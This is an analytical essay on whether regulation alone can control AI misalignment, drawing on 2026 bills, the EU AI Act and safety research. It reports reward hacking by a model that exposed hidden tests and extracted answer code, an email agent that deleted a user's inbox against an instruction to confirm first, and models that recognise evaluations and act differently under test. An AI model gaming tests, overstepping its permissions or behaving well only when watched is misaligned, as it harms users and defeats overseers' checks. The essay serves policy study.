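# Can Regulation Alone Manage AI Misalignment?

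## The claim and the terms it uses

AI misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers and users did not intend and would not approve of. One response is regulation, meaning binding public rules enforced by a public body that can inspect, issue orders and impose penalties. People who work on the problem disagree about whether regulation alone can keep misaligned systems under control. Those who think it cannot commonly argue that rules arrive late, that no single government has authority over the whole industry, and that regulated companies have considerable influence over the rules.

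The question became practical in the United States at the end of 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI in December, describes Trump's preference for "self-policing" and cites a poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious bills before Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to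 block dangerous models.

### Misalignment, misuse and defects

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, calls a system misaligned when it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. This definition includes mundane cases as well as alarming ones.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on a set of software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. This behaviour is usually called reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut that scores well without doing the intended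 job.

An AI agent can also exceed its authority. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm with her before acting. It had worked properly on a small trial inbox, but on her full inbox it began deleting messages, and she could not stop it from her phone. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her as saying she ran to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb".

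The inbox case also shows that the boundary of misalignment is unclear. The summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes a malfunctioning agent that ignored a safety rule. Yue's explanation, in the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry, is that the agent lost the instruction during context compaction, the step in which an agent condenses a long history to fit the limited text its model can take in. If so, the agent was not defying the instruction, and the failure could be classed as either misalignment or a bug.

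Whether the agent was misaligned depends on the definition. It did what neither its user nor (presumably) its developer wanted, which is enough for the broad definition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), reserves the word "misalignment" for harm that a system *knowingly* causes against its developer's intent. It classes harm that a system causes unknowingly as a mistake, such as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Even this narrower definition is fairly broad, since it counts an "instinctive" bias from training as a kind of knowing.

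The distinction matters for law because ordinary engineering can address ordinary product defects. Shah and colleagues expect testing and similar practices to work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones. Testing gives weaker assurance about a system that can detect when it is being tested, because the system could behave better during the test, which a faulty brake cannot do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests.

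Misuse is a different problem, in which a person deliberately instructs the system to cause harm, as when a hacker uses a model to attack infrastructure. The law has a familiar response, which is to find and punish that person. With misalignment, nobody intended the harm, so a rule has to cover how the developer built, tested and released the system. Success against one problem can also worsen the other, because a system that faithfully does what people ask will do so for malicious people too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

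### What counts as regulation

Koop and Lodge (2017), in *What is regulation?*, examined how scholars across disciplines use the word and found wide agreement on a prototype in which public bodies intervene intentionally and directly in private economic activity, through binding standards, monitoring and sanctions. The claim that regulation "alone" falls short depends on this sense of the word. The broadest sense they record covers every mechanism of social control, including unintentional and non-state ones, and would make the claim empty because nothing would remain outside regulation to supplement it.

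Court liability is closely related to regulation, but this report counts it separately. Under liability, an injured party sues after the harm, and a court decides who pays. One statute can contain both. The regulatory part of the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues rate the strongest of the three bills, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

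Company policy is easier to distinguish from regulation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI itself decided when to pause access and when to restore it. Voluntary accords such as the September one involve other signatories, and anyone who backs out faces some public embarrassment but no penalty.

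Outside evaluation can resemble regulation without being regulation. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review and considers the arrangement a good step, but it also says the public should not rely on it as robust formal oversight.

### "Alone", "reliably" and "at scale"

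Here, "alone" means that developers do only what enforceable rules require, with no help from lawsuits, conscience or voluntary promises. This reading is more useful than the literal one, which makes the claim trivially true because regulation always depends on engineers to fix models. Under the more useful reading, an audit required by law counts as part of regulation, but a method for checking alignment that nobody has invented yet does not, because a regulator cannot order a developer to use it. Shah and colleagues make the converse point about their own technical work, calling it "only half of the picture" without effective governance.

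"Reliably" raises the bar from usually working to failing rarely enough, given what a failure costs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a rule cuts harmful actions from one task in ten thousand to one in a million. That is a 99% reduction, and most regulators would be delighted with it. If each task fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ tasks is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

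If $p$ is one in a million, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure in a million tasks, and at least one is nearly certain in ten million. These figures assume that failures are independent, which is generous because copies of one model share its flaws. Shared flaws would tend to cluster failures, with more days without any and some days when the same thing goes wrong in many places at once.

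The term "at scale" introduces that large $n$, and the number of copies is only one source of it. OpenAI notes that a model that works on a problem for a long time has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Passing a safety check on short tasks may therefore be weak evidence of safety on long ones.

Whether the leftover failures matter depends on how much harm they do. Ten lost inboxes a day across a country is a nuisance, but one failure that takes down critical infrastructure is far more serious. Experts disagree sharply about how bad the worst failures could be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some experts think humans could permanently lose control of AI systems, with outcomes as bad as extinction, while others find this implausible. Two people can therefore accept the same failure rate and still disagree about whether regulation is reliable, because they expect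 different worst cases. The standard for "reliable" can also be too strict. If it means no failures ever, every safety measure anyone has tried falls short, so the argument shows nothing about regulation in particular.

### The argument

In numbered form, the argument runs:

1. Alignment is hard to specify and verify in a rule.
2. Rules come late, after the systems they are meant to govern.
3. Different countries, and different states within the US, hold separate pieces of the authority.
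4. The companies under the rules help to shape them.
5. Enforcement does not bind the largest firms.

Therefore regulation alone does not reliably control misalignment at scale.

Specification is difficult in the first place because the science is unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls alignment an open scientific problem, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says more research is needed on both specifying what a system is for and verifying that it works as specified. METR, for example, measures a model by the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR regards neither as a robust measurement. A legal threshold based on such a number would depend heavily on how the tester treated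 cheating.

The SAFE AI Act illustrates how regulation can come late, as its supporters concede. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that regulators also act late because they concentrate on deployment and monitoring, by which time the design choices that matter have already had their effects. Authority remains divided, since Congress has not settled whether federal law should displace state law.

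Companies can influence regulation without doing anything corrupt. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief by Neel Guha and colleagues, points out that only a small number of private, self-interested actors know about the risks, so legislators rely on industry expertise. This connects the premises, because the harder alignment is to define, the more a regulator needs the developer's help in defining it. An industry can use that dependence to turn rules to its own advantage, but the dependence doesn't prove that it has.

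The enforcement premise needs the most care. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a pending House bill, the Homeland Security Department could order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying it. Yet Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others, which is where the agent break-in that preceded the bill began. A redraft could close that gap, so it does not establish the premise, which would require evidence that large firms are escaping rules already in force.

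The premises could all be true and the conclusion still false. They describe weaknesses in regulation, and the conclusion depends on those weaknesses adding up to unreliability. The weaknesses might instead partly offset each other. Delay can give a regulator time to learn what the technology does, and a company may find a dozen authorities harder to influence than a single agency. The weaknesses might also be faults of current regulation that better design could remove. A critic has to show either that a premise is false or that the inference from the premises is weak.

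The conclusion can be true even if regulation prevents most of the harm, even if regulation is indispensable, and even if company policy alone would be worse. Showing that regulation does some good therefore does not refute it.

### Who holds what

People who want much stronger regulation often accept most of the premises and treat them as a list of problems to fix. Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that technology executives have shown they cannot police themselves, so Congress must pass laws. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants mandatory audits for every frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models). Nat Purser, who works there, sees a real chance of federal legislation in the next Congress. Others go further. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI beyond human-level intelligence), and a campaign group called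 Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development.

A ban is probably the most direct challenge to the argument, because regulators would not need the first premise's description of an aligned system if the law prohibited building the system at all. The law would still have to define what it forbids, and it would have to be enforced across borders and against the richest companies, so the argument against a ban would depend entirely on the premises about divided authority and enforcement.

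Those who regard governments as poor stewards accept the conclusion but think it too mild. They think the harm from a disaster would fall mostly outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so officials have little reason to consider it, while military rivalry gives them a reason to push AI forward. They also expect rules to drift towards protecting organised interests, and cite environmental review laws that now hold up clean energy projects. One reply is that other rules, such as the bans on leaded petrol, did roughly what their advocates hoped, and that a government can restrain private developers whatever its army does. Trump, by contrast, resists regulation because he sees the industry as vital to international competition and the stock market. That objection concerns the damage rules might do and doesn't address whether they would work.

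The remaining position is a mixture. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want checks and balances among the state, companies, the public and AI systems themselves, which they treat as a fourth kind of actor in society. Guha and his co-authors, writing in 2023, warn that rules can fail to address the risk they target or conflict with other goals, and that licensing could entrench a few rich companies. They make the more modest proposal of compulsory reporting of harmful incidents and third-party audits under government oversight, so that officials learn what the companies know before committing to heavier rules. Hashim and colleagues, writing three years later, regard even an 18-month wait as very long.

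## Why misalignment is hard to put into a rule

A law against misalignment has to regulate something an inspector can check. It could regulate what goes into a model, how the developer works, or what the finished system does. A developer could follow any of these rules in good faith and still release a misaligned model, though for a different reason in each case.

### Inputs, process and outcomes

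The usual input rule sets a threshold of training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Several laws, California's among them, use $10^{26}$ operations. A common approximation for training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. The attraction for a regulator is that a developer can do this sum before training starts.

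A compute threshold doesn't measure what a model will try to do. Two models could be trained with the same amount of compute, and one could be misaligned because its developer rewarded the wrong behaviour. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for the damage a misaligned model could do. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), the law review article behind the Stanford brief, questions the link between compute and capability. Better algorithms let small models match larger ones, and developers can make a model more capable after its main training run by training it further or connecting it to other software. Stanford HAI adds that a firm could stay under a threshold by building several smaller models and combining their outputs. A threshold works better as a filter for choosing which developers to examine, but the regulator then needs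 another rule for examining them.

Process rules typically require a developer to publish a safety framework (a document setting out which dangers it tests for and how it will respond), run the tests, and report serious incidents. A firm can do all of this conscientiously and still have a misaligned model if the tests miss the problem or nobody recognises a serious incident as one. The incident with Summer Yue's inbox, for example, might go unreported, because an engineer who blamed the lost instruction could reasonably file it as a bug. A less conscientious firm could comply with the rules by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

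An outcome rule forbids a result, such as deleting a user's data without permission. Regulators can write one without a theory of alignment, and developers can comply using whatever method works. The hard part is choosing which result to forbid. A narrow prohibition covers one symptom of misalignment, and a misaligned model may have others. A broad one, such as a ban on acting against the developer's intentions, covers them all, but a court must then work out what the developer intended in a situation the developer probably never considered. In either case, a misaligned model complies until it does the forbidden thing. That is tolerable for lost emails, because the regulator can fine the developer and the developer can fix the model. If the first failure could be a catastrophe, the rule helps only to the extent that the threat of punishment makes developers careful beforehand.

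### Regulation's own alignment problem

Guha and colleagues compare regulating AI to training it. A developer has to turn what people value into a training objective, and training has to turn that objective into behaviour. Something can be lost at either step. Similarly, a legislator turns a value into a legal requirement, and firms turn that requirement into conduct. A loss at either of these steps is "vertical misalignment", or regulatory mismatch. "Horizontal misalignment" is a conflict between two regulatory goals, where getting more of one means getting less of the other.

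One of their examples of mismatch is differential privacy, a technique that protects people by adding statistical noise to data. The protection depends on numerical settings, and a firm can choose settings that provide almost no protection. A law that required the technique without guidance on the settings could achieve very little. A law that required "alignment testing" without specifying the tests or the passing score would have the same weakness.

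Another example comes from hiring. US guidance treats a selection process as suspect if it picks a protected group at less than 80% of the majority's rate. Firms commonly meet this target in software by discarding data that correlate closely with group membership. Those data may include the best predictor of job performance, so the ratio can improve while hiring gets worse. This closely resembles the reward hacking that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol, except that here a company is trying to raise the score.

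Horizontal conflicts are harder to fix with better drafting. When the White House ordered federal agencies to assess their programmes for racial disparities, 21 of 25 reported problems with data, and privacy law restricts the demographic information that agencies can collect. Rules on misalignment would face conflicts too. Restricting access to a powerful model keeps it from careless users, but also from outside researchers who might find its flaws. Requiring a new audit after every update would catch some bad updates but delay good ones, including repairs. Making a model more obedient also makes it more useful to criminals, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe.

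Most of the article's examples concern bias, privacy and misuse, and Guha and colleagues set aside the technical alignment problem. Their analysis still applies fairly well to misalignment, but one of their remedies does not. For biological weapons, they suggest that policing the laboratories that can make pathogens may achieve more than restricting language models. There is no such separate target for misalignment, because the harm starts with the model. The nearest equivalent is to regulate what people connect the model to.

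### Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing

The same article assesses four instruments that legislators often propose. Disclosure, which requires developers to publish information about their systems, is the easiest to enact because legislators can agree that the public should be informed without agreeing on how dangerous the systems are. However, developers can only disclose what they know, and researchers have no settled way to explain why a large model produced a particular output, or even to measure how good an explanation is. An honest disclosure about misalignment might therefore consist largely of admissions of ignorance, which would be worth reading but would not control the misalignment.

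Registration means filing information with the government. A regulator who wants to register models with dangerous capabilities needs a way to measure danger, and machine learning has no agreed measure. Officials would also have to check the filings. Guha and colleagues cite an investigation of clinical trials in which almost 55% of the sampled trials had broken federal reporting rules, while officials avoided imposing penalties. A register would still help with misalignment when related models share a flaw. Stanford HAI suggests that once one model has failed, officials could look up which others might be susceptible.

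Under licensing, a developer needs permission before it builds or releases a model, so the regulator needs a standard for granting it. Car regulators can design a crash test because they know what crashes look like. Researchers call general-purpose models "taskless" because nobody knows during training everything people will use them for, so an AI regulator has no equivalent event to simulate. Developers also keep changing models after release, so the regulator would have to decide which changes are large enough to need a new licence.

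Auditing checks a system or a company against a standard, and technical standards take a long time to write. US agencies began researching automated fingerprint matching in 1967 and published a standard on fingerprint ridges in 1986. American airports and visa offices began collecting all ten fingerprints in 2008. AI models, unlike human fingers, change while standards are being written. Precise standards still appear worthwhile, since rules-based financial audits in Belgium reduced auditors' errors and made auditors more independent.

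The four instruments can still be useful, and Guha and colleagues recommend audits and incident reports. But all four depend on someone being able to describe a good model, or at least recognise a bad one.

### Finding a model and judging it

In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, the physicist Steven Koonin distinguishes between regulating AI applications and regulating frontier development, which people often conflate. He considers regulating applications, such as AI in lending, medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, feasible and already under way. He thinks traditional regulation is much less effective for frontier development, the large-scale training that produces the next generation of models.

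An application has a specific task, which a general-purpose model lacks, so a regulator can say what a diagnostic system should do and count its mistakes. A regulator could also require an email agent to get confirmation before deleting anything. These rules reduce the harm from misalignment without defining it. But they don't cover what a model does inside its developer's own systems before it has any application, which is where the break-in that preceded the AI Kill Switch Act began.

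Koonin bases much of his pessimism about frontier development on what he calls the verification problem. Nuclear weapons need enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials, so satellites can spot the facilities and inspectors can count the material. Biological weapons leave fainter traces, but companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and large trials need human or animal subjects. AI training has no comparable signature. A data centre training a language model looks much like one forecasting the weather, and anyone with the finished model file can copy it in seconds.

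This argument is about detecting development from outside, and it would apply even if every model were perfectly aligned. Determining whether a known model is aligned is a separate problem, which better detection would not solve. An inspector who finds weapons-grade uranium knows what it is, but an inspector with complete access to an AI model could study it for months and still not know how it would behave in use.

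Detection is also easier for a domestic regulator than Koonin's example implies. He describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained on rented computers. By the approximation above, that model would need about 240 trillion tokens of training data to reach the $10^{26}$ threshold. He also notes that a small number of private companies do most frontier development, and a regulator can find them. Detection matters far more for treaties and for developers outside the regulator's reach.

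Koonin comes closer to the alignment question when he says that mandatory safety tests before release are unlikely to work. He argues that the risks are too broad, people use models in too many ways, and the technology moves too fast. He offers no evidence beyond these reasons, which also apply to computers in general, and people do manage to test those. The better reason to doubt that such tests would work is specific to AI.

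### Whether tests reveal behaviour in use

A safety test is informative if the system behaves the same way in use as it did in the test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that a model recognised evaluations more often as training went on, with the rate rising from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. A single run cannot establish the rate for models that companies release, but it shows that the tendency can grow during training. A test may therefore be less informative about a later version of a model than about an early one.

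If a model recognises one test in five, an auditor who knows which tests it recognised can set them aside and judge the model on the rest. One way to identify them is to read the reasoning the model writes before it acts, where it may write that the situation looks like a test. But in September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. That weakens this method of identifying recognised tests, though it doesn't show that Astra is misaligned or that monitoring it has become worthless.

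Both findings also affect how a regulator should word a rule. If the rule required developers to "monitor the model's reasoning", a developer could comply just as easily after the reasoning became less informative, by running the same monitoring program on the same schedule and filing the same report.

### A duty to "show the model is aligned"

Suppose a legislature orders every frontier developer to show that its model is aligned before release. The regulator would then have to tell auditors what to look for. New York City faced the same problem with an easier concept, bias, when it required audits of hiring software. The city postponed enforcement twice as companies asked what the law meant, and its final rule specified "impact ratios" by sex and race or ethnicity. According to Guha and colleagues, people still disagreed about what the rule required.

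An alignment checklist might look like this:

| Checklist item | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has a written specification of intended behaviour | The developer has decided what it wants | Whether the specification fits situations nobody foresaw |
| The model takes no forbidden action in 1,000 test tasks | Its failure rate on tasks like these is probably below 0.3% | How it behaves on other tasks, or when it does not suspect a test |
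| The developer monitors the model's reasoning | A monitoring program is running | Whether the reasoning reveals what the model will do |
| Staff have a procedure for reporting incidents | They know whom to tell | Incidents that nobody recognises |

The 0.3% comes from the failure-rate arithmetic in the previous section. With $p$ again the chance of failing a task, a model passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that at 5% gives the highest failure rate that the results leave reasonably plausible:

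$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 1,000 clean tests, $p$ is about 0.3%. A model that failed at that rate would produce around 3,000 failures in a million tasks. To support a claim of one failure in a million, the auditor would need about three million clean tests, all resembling real use. Automation might make it possible to run that many tests, but making them realistic is much harder, particularly if the model can distinguish tests from real use.

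Passing this checklist therefore proves that the developer followed a procedure and that the model behaved well on a particular set of tasks. The checklist is useful because it would catch careless companies and grossly faulty models, but people may mistake the certificate for proof of alignment. HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit, although Guha and colleagues say the company appears to have severely limited what the auditor examined. Koonin warns that even simple-sounding documentation requirements can become "compliance theater".

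A better checklist would narrow the gap somewhat. Regulators could require developers to register their tests before running them, as researchers do with clinical trials, which would make it harder to report only the flattering results. Guha and colleagues also describe audits that check whether a company follows its own internal controls, a method already common in cybersecurity. These audits adapt easily to new technology because the regulator doesn't have to rewrite a technical standard each time. But a company with weak controls could still pass by following them.

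### Safety cases

Regulators in other fields also govern things they cannot fully measure. They cannot observe every future flight or patient, so they approve aircraft and drugs by examining how the maker worked and what evidence it gathered. Despite his doubts, Koonin sees merit in supervising AI companies somewhat as examiners supervise banks, with continuous contact, confidential disclosure and the power to demand fixes before a problem becomes public.

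The most developed version of this approach is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer starts with a claim, for example that an office agent will not permanently destroy a customer's records, and breaks it into parts: the agent has no access to the backups, a separate program blocks mass deletions, and staff can restore lost files within a day. The developer then supplies evidence for each part, and the regulator looks for the weakest one.

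This has two advantages over a checklist. First, the developer has to explain why its evidence applies to real use, so it must address a model's ability to recognise tests, which a checklist might omit. Second, the developer doesn't have to prove that the model is aligned. In the office example, the argument depends on what the agent can reach, so it would hold even if the agent wanted to destroy the records.

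Requiring a safety case also changes what happens when nobody knows whether a model is safe. If a regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous before stopping it, the immaturity of alignment science favours release, whereas if the developer has to prove that the model is safe, the same ignorance favours refusal. A legislature could therefore control misaligned models without defining alignment, if it were willing to block some aligned models whose developers could not make their case. The first premise of the argument is true of rules that certify alignment, but it is a much weaker objection to rules that withhold permission. Whether a government would keep refusing a product that rich companies and many voters want is a political question.

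The approach still depends on people who can find the flaw in an expert's argument. Guha and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government in the figures for 2022. Judgement also varies. In a study of health inspections, inspectors who saw identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about whether to cite a major violation. Training and peer review improved their consistency in a randomised trial, so money and effort can reduce the problem, although neural networks are much harder to inspect than kitchens.

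The lack of evidence is a harder limit to overcome. An aircraft engineer can draw on decades of records about how metal parts fail, while a new AI model has no such record and may not behave like its predecessor. Limiting what a system can access works well for an office agent with one job. As companies give agents wider access and longer tasks, fewer barriers remain, and the argument that a system is safe depends more on predicting how the model will behave. Koonin puts his hope in interpretability research, which tries to work out from a network's internals what it has learned and how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions. He wants governments to fund it as a public good because companies have too little reason to pay for findings that everyone can use.

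## How far regulation lags, and whether lag is a fault

A duty to present a safety case would control nothing until a legislature enacted it and a regulator could enforce it. The argument's second premise is that these steps take too long. Two well-known ideas, the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma, support this premise. They describe different problems and call for different remedies, though people often treat them as one.

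### Speed and knowledge

The legal scholar Gary Marchant set out the pacing problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). He argued that technology was accelerating while the institutions that make and apply law were, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures rarely take up a subject, often do so after a disaster, and may then leave it alone for decades. American agencies have to produce more and more analysis to defend a new rule in court, a build-up that administrative lawyers call ossification. Courts follow precedent and can take years over a single case. In 2001, a federal appeals court ruled on the government's antitrust case against Microsoft over conduct from six years earlier, a gap that the court said "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

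Marchant adds that legislators often write laws as if the world will stay as it is. In 1990 the US Congress set increasingly strict requirements for states with too much ozone in their air, and tied them to the ozone standard then in force. The same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the requirements stopped making sense, and a good deal of litigation followed. Compute thresholds could go wrong in the same way. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) warns that thresholds meant to catch only the very largest models will come to cover many more than intended.

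David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is still easy to control, people don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). His example was the car. In 1908 its design was easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. The harms are now obvious, but so much depends on the car that changing it means changing many other things too.

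A legislature that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it could still lack the knowledge to regulate well. It would have known nothing about smog in 1908, and it would not know today how to verify that a model is aligned. Even a technology that developed slowly could become too entrenched to change by the time anyone understood its harms.

Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless and recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. He also advised keeping several technical options open so that society doesn't come to rely on one. Croy (1996) objects in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. He thinks most technologies are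 in a period between total ignorance and total entrenchment, when people can predict some things.

Misalignment appears to be in that middle period. Researchers can describe the kinds of failure to expect, but not when they will happen or how bad they will be. How easy a mistake is to correct depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, as OpenAI did when it paused internal access to one of its models. If anyone can download the model, copies will survive whatever the developer or a regulator decides later. Even a model that is technically easy to withdraw becomes harder to withdraw in practice once hospitals and banks depend on it.

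### Four stages of delay in the EU

Regulatory lag builds up in four stages: recognising the problem, legislating, putting the law into effect, and enforcing it. The EU AI Act shows how long each can take.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal did not define general-purpose AI and covered only systems designed for specific purposes, as Tekla Emborg explains in *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and reached 100 million users in two months, which had taken Facebook four and a half years. The EU therefore recognised the problem of general-purpose AI only when the bill was well into the legislative process, and in the final weeks of talks in December 2023, negotiators were still fighting over whether to include the most capable models.

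The EU's member governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, a little over three years after it was proposed. The Act entered into force that August, but the duties on developers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2025. Some of the delay after approval is deliberate, since companies need time to prepare and officials to write guidance.

For another year, the Commission had no power to enforce those duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also fine a company for refusing a request for information. They apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Strictly speaking, the fourth stage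 ends only when the Commission uses these powers against a developer that has broken the rules.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were the core of the original proposal, are taking longer still. They cover uses such as predicting whether a person will reoffend. In July 2026 an amending law, which had as much to do with politics as with readiness, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date is more than seven years after the proposal. The duties on general-purpose models took effect sooner, even though the drafters left them out at first, so the novelty of a technology can't be the only cause of delay.

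### The delay in doublings

One way to judge these delays is to ask how far AI advanced in the meantime. If a quantity doubles every $T$ days, then over $t$ days it grows by a factor of

$$2^{t/T}$$

In METR's full series, which starts in 2019, the length of task that leading models complete in half of attempts doubles every 196.5 days. The Act took 1,929 days to get from proposal to enforcement powers. Over that period, task length would double nearly ten times at METR's rate, growing about 900-fold.

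| Step | End date | Days | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to adoption | 21 May 2024 | 1,126 | 53-fold |
| Adoption to duties on models | 2 August 2025 | 438 | 4.7-fold |
| Duties to enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | 365 | 3.6-fold |
| Whole period | | 1,929 | About 900-fold |

The result depends heavily on the starting date. The 2021 proposal did not address general-purpose models, so it would be fair to count from the release of ChatGPT, which gives 1,341 days and growth of about 110-fold.

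It depends even more on how fast task length grows. If Congress froze state AI laws for three years, a period that comes up in the preemption debate, task length would grow about 48-fold during the freeze at METR's full-series rate. Anthropic said in June 2026 that task length was doubling roughly every four months, which would mean nine doublings in three years, or about 500-fold growth.

None of these figures measures danger. A model that can work for longer has more opportunity to do harm, but it may be better or worse aligned than its predecessors. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, so it is hard to check whether the trend has continued among the most capable models. A 900-fold increase in task length also does not make a law 900 times less useful. A duty to report serious incidents suits a model that works for a week about as well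 as one that works for a minute, but a mandatory test made up of one-minute tasks would be nearly worthless for the model that works for a week. The calculation therefore matters most for rules that contain technical details.

In principle, a government could close the gap by slowing the technology down, but Marchant considered this highly unlikely for technologies with economic or military value. Emborg concentrates on speeding up oversight, for example by letting the Commission amend the list of high-risk uses without new legislation. She also thinks policymakers lose an important option when they dismiss slowing down without studying it, and she suggests they work out what an emergency brake on highly capable AI would look like.

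### The value of waiting

Some people think the delay is an advantage. In *The Value of Waiting*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, draws on the idea of a "real option" in finance, which is a company's right to invest later without any obligation to do so. The option is valuable because the company may learn in the meantime that the investment is a bad one. Rinehart argues that regulators hold a similar option, since they can act now or wait until they know what needs regulating, and that a rule passed too early gives up some of this flexibility.

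It is possible to state the condition under which waiting is better. Let $p$ be the probability that a suspected danger is real, $C$ the cost of a rule, and $L$ the extra harm that will occur during the wait if the danger is real. Suppose that waiting reveals whether the danger is real, and that the rule will work just as well later. A government that acts now wastes $C$ if there is no danger, and a government that waits suffers $L$ if there is. Waiting is better when

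$$pL < (1-p)C$$

If there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, the government should wait unless the harm during the wait would exceed nine times the cost of the rule. Many proposals for early regulation would probably fail this fairly demanding test.

Sometimes the problem even fades without the remedy the government wanted. A post on the Technology Liberation Front (2018), a technology policy blog, cites the Microsoft case. The government settled for far less than the break-up it had sought, yet Firefox and later Chrome became serious competitors to Microsoft's browser. The post suggests that people who favour innovation can see the pacing problem as more of a "pacing benefit", though it accepts that some technologies could do enough harm to need oversight.

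Misalignment is a difficult case for this argument because $L$ could be enormous. If the first serious failure is irreversible, even a small $p$ can make waiting the worse choice. A critic of early regulation could fairly reply that anyone can justify any rule by imagining a large enough disaster. But some reasons to doubt the two suppositions don't depend on how large the disaster would be.

The first supposition was that waiting reveals the truth. People do learn something from small failures. For example, the agent break-in that preceded the AI Kill Switch Act drew lawmakers' attention to a danger without causing a catastrophe. They learn less from a quiet period, because if models behave better when they recognise a test, a dangerous model could produce several years of good test results just as a safe one could.

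The second supposition, that a rule will work just as well later, contradicts the control side of Collingridge's dilemma. Competition can correct some of the failures in the meantime, since customers will abandon an agent that deletes their email, but they have much less reason to abandon one that works well for them and harms strangers.

Rinehart responds to worries about existential risk by saying that detection matters more than prevention, but he doesn't develop the point. Detection is valuable, but it requires access to the systems, which a developer under no legal duty can refuse. The compulsory incident reports and audits that Guha and colleagues propose would provide some of that access at a much lower cost than licensing. Such rules make waiting more informative, so the option-value argument supports passing them early.

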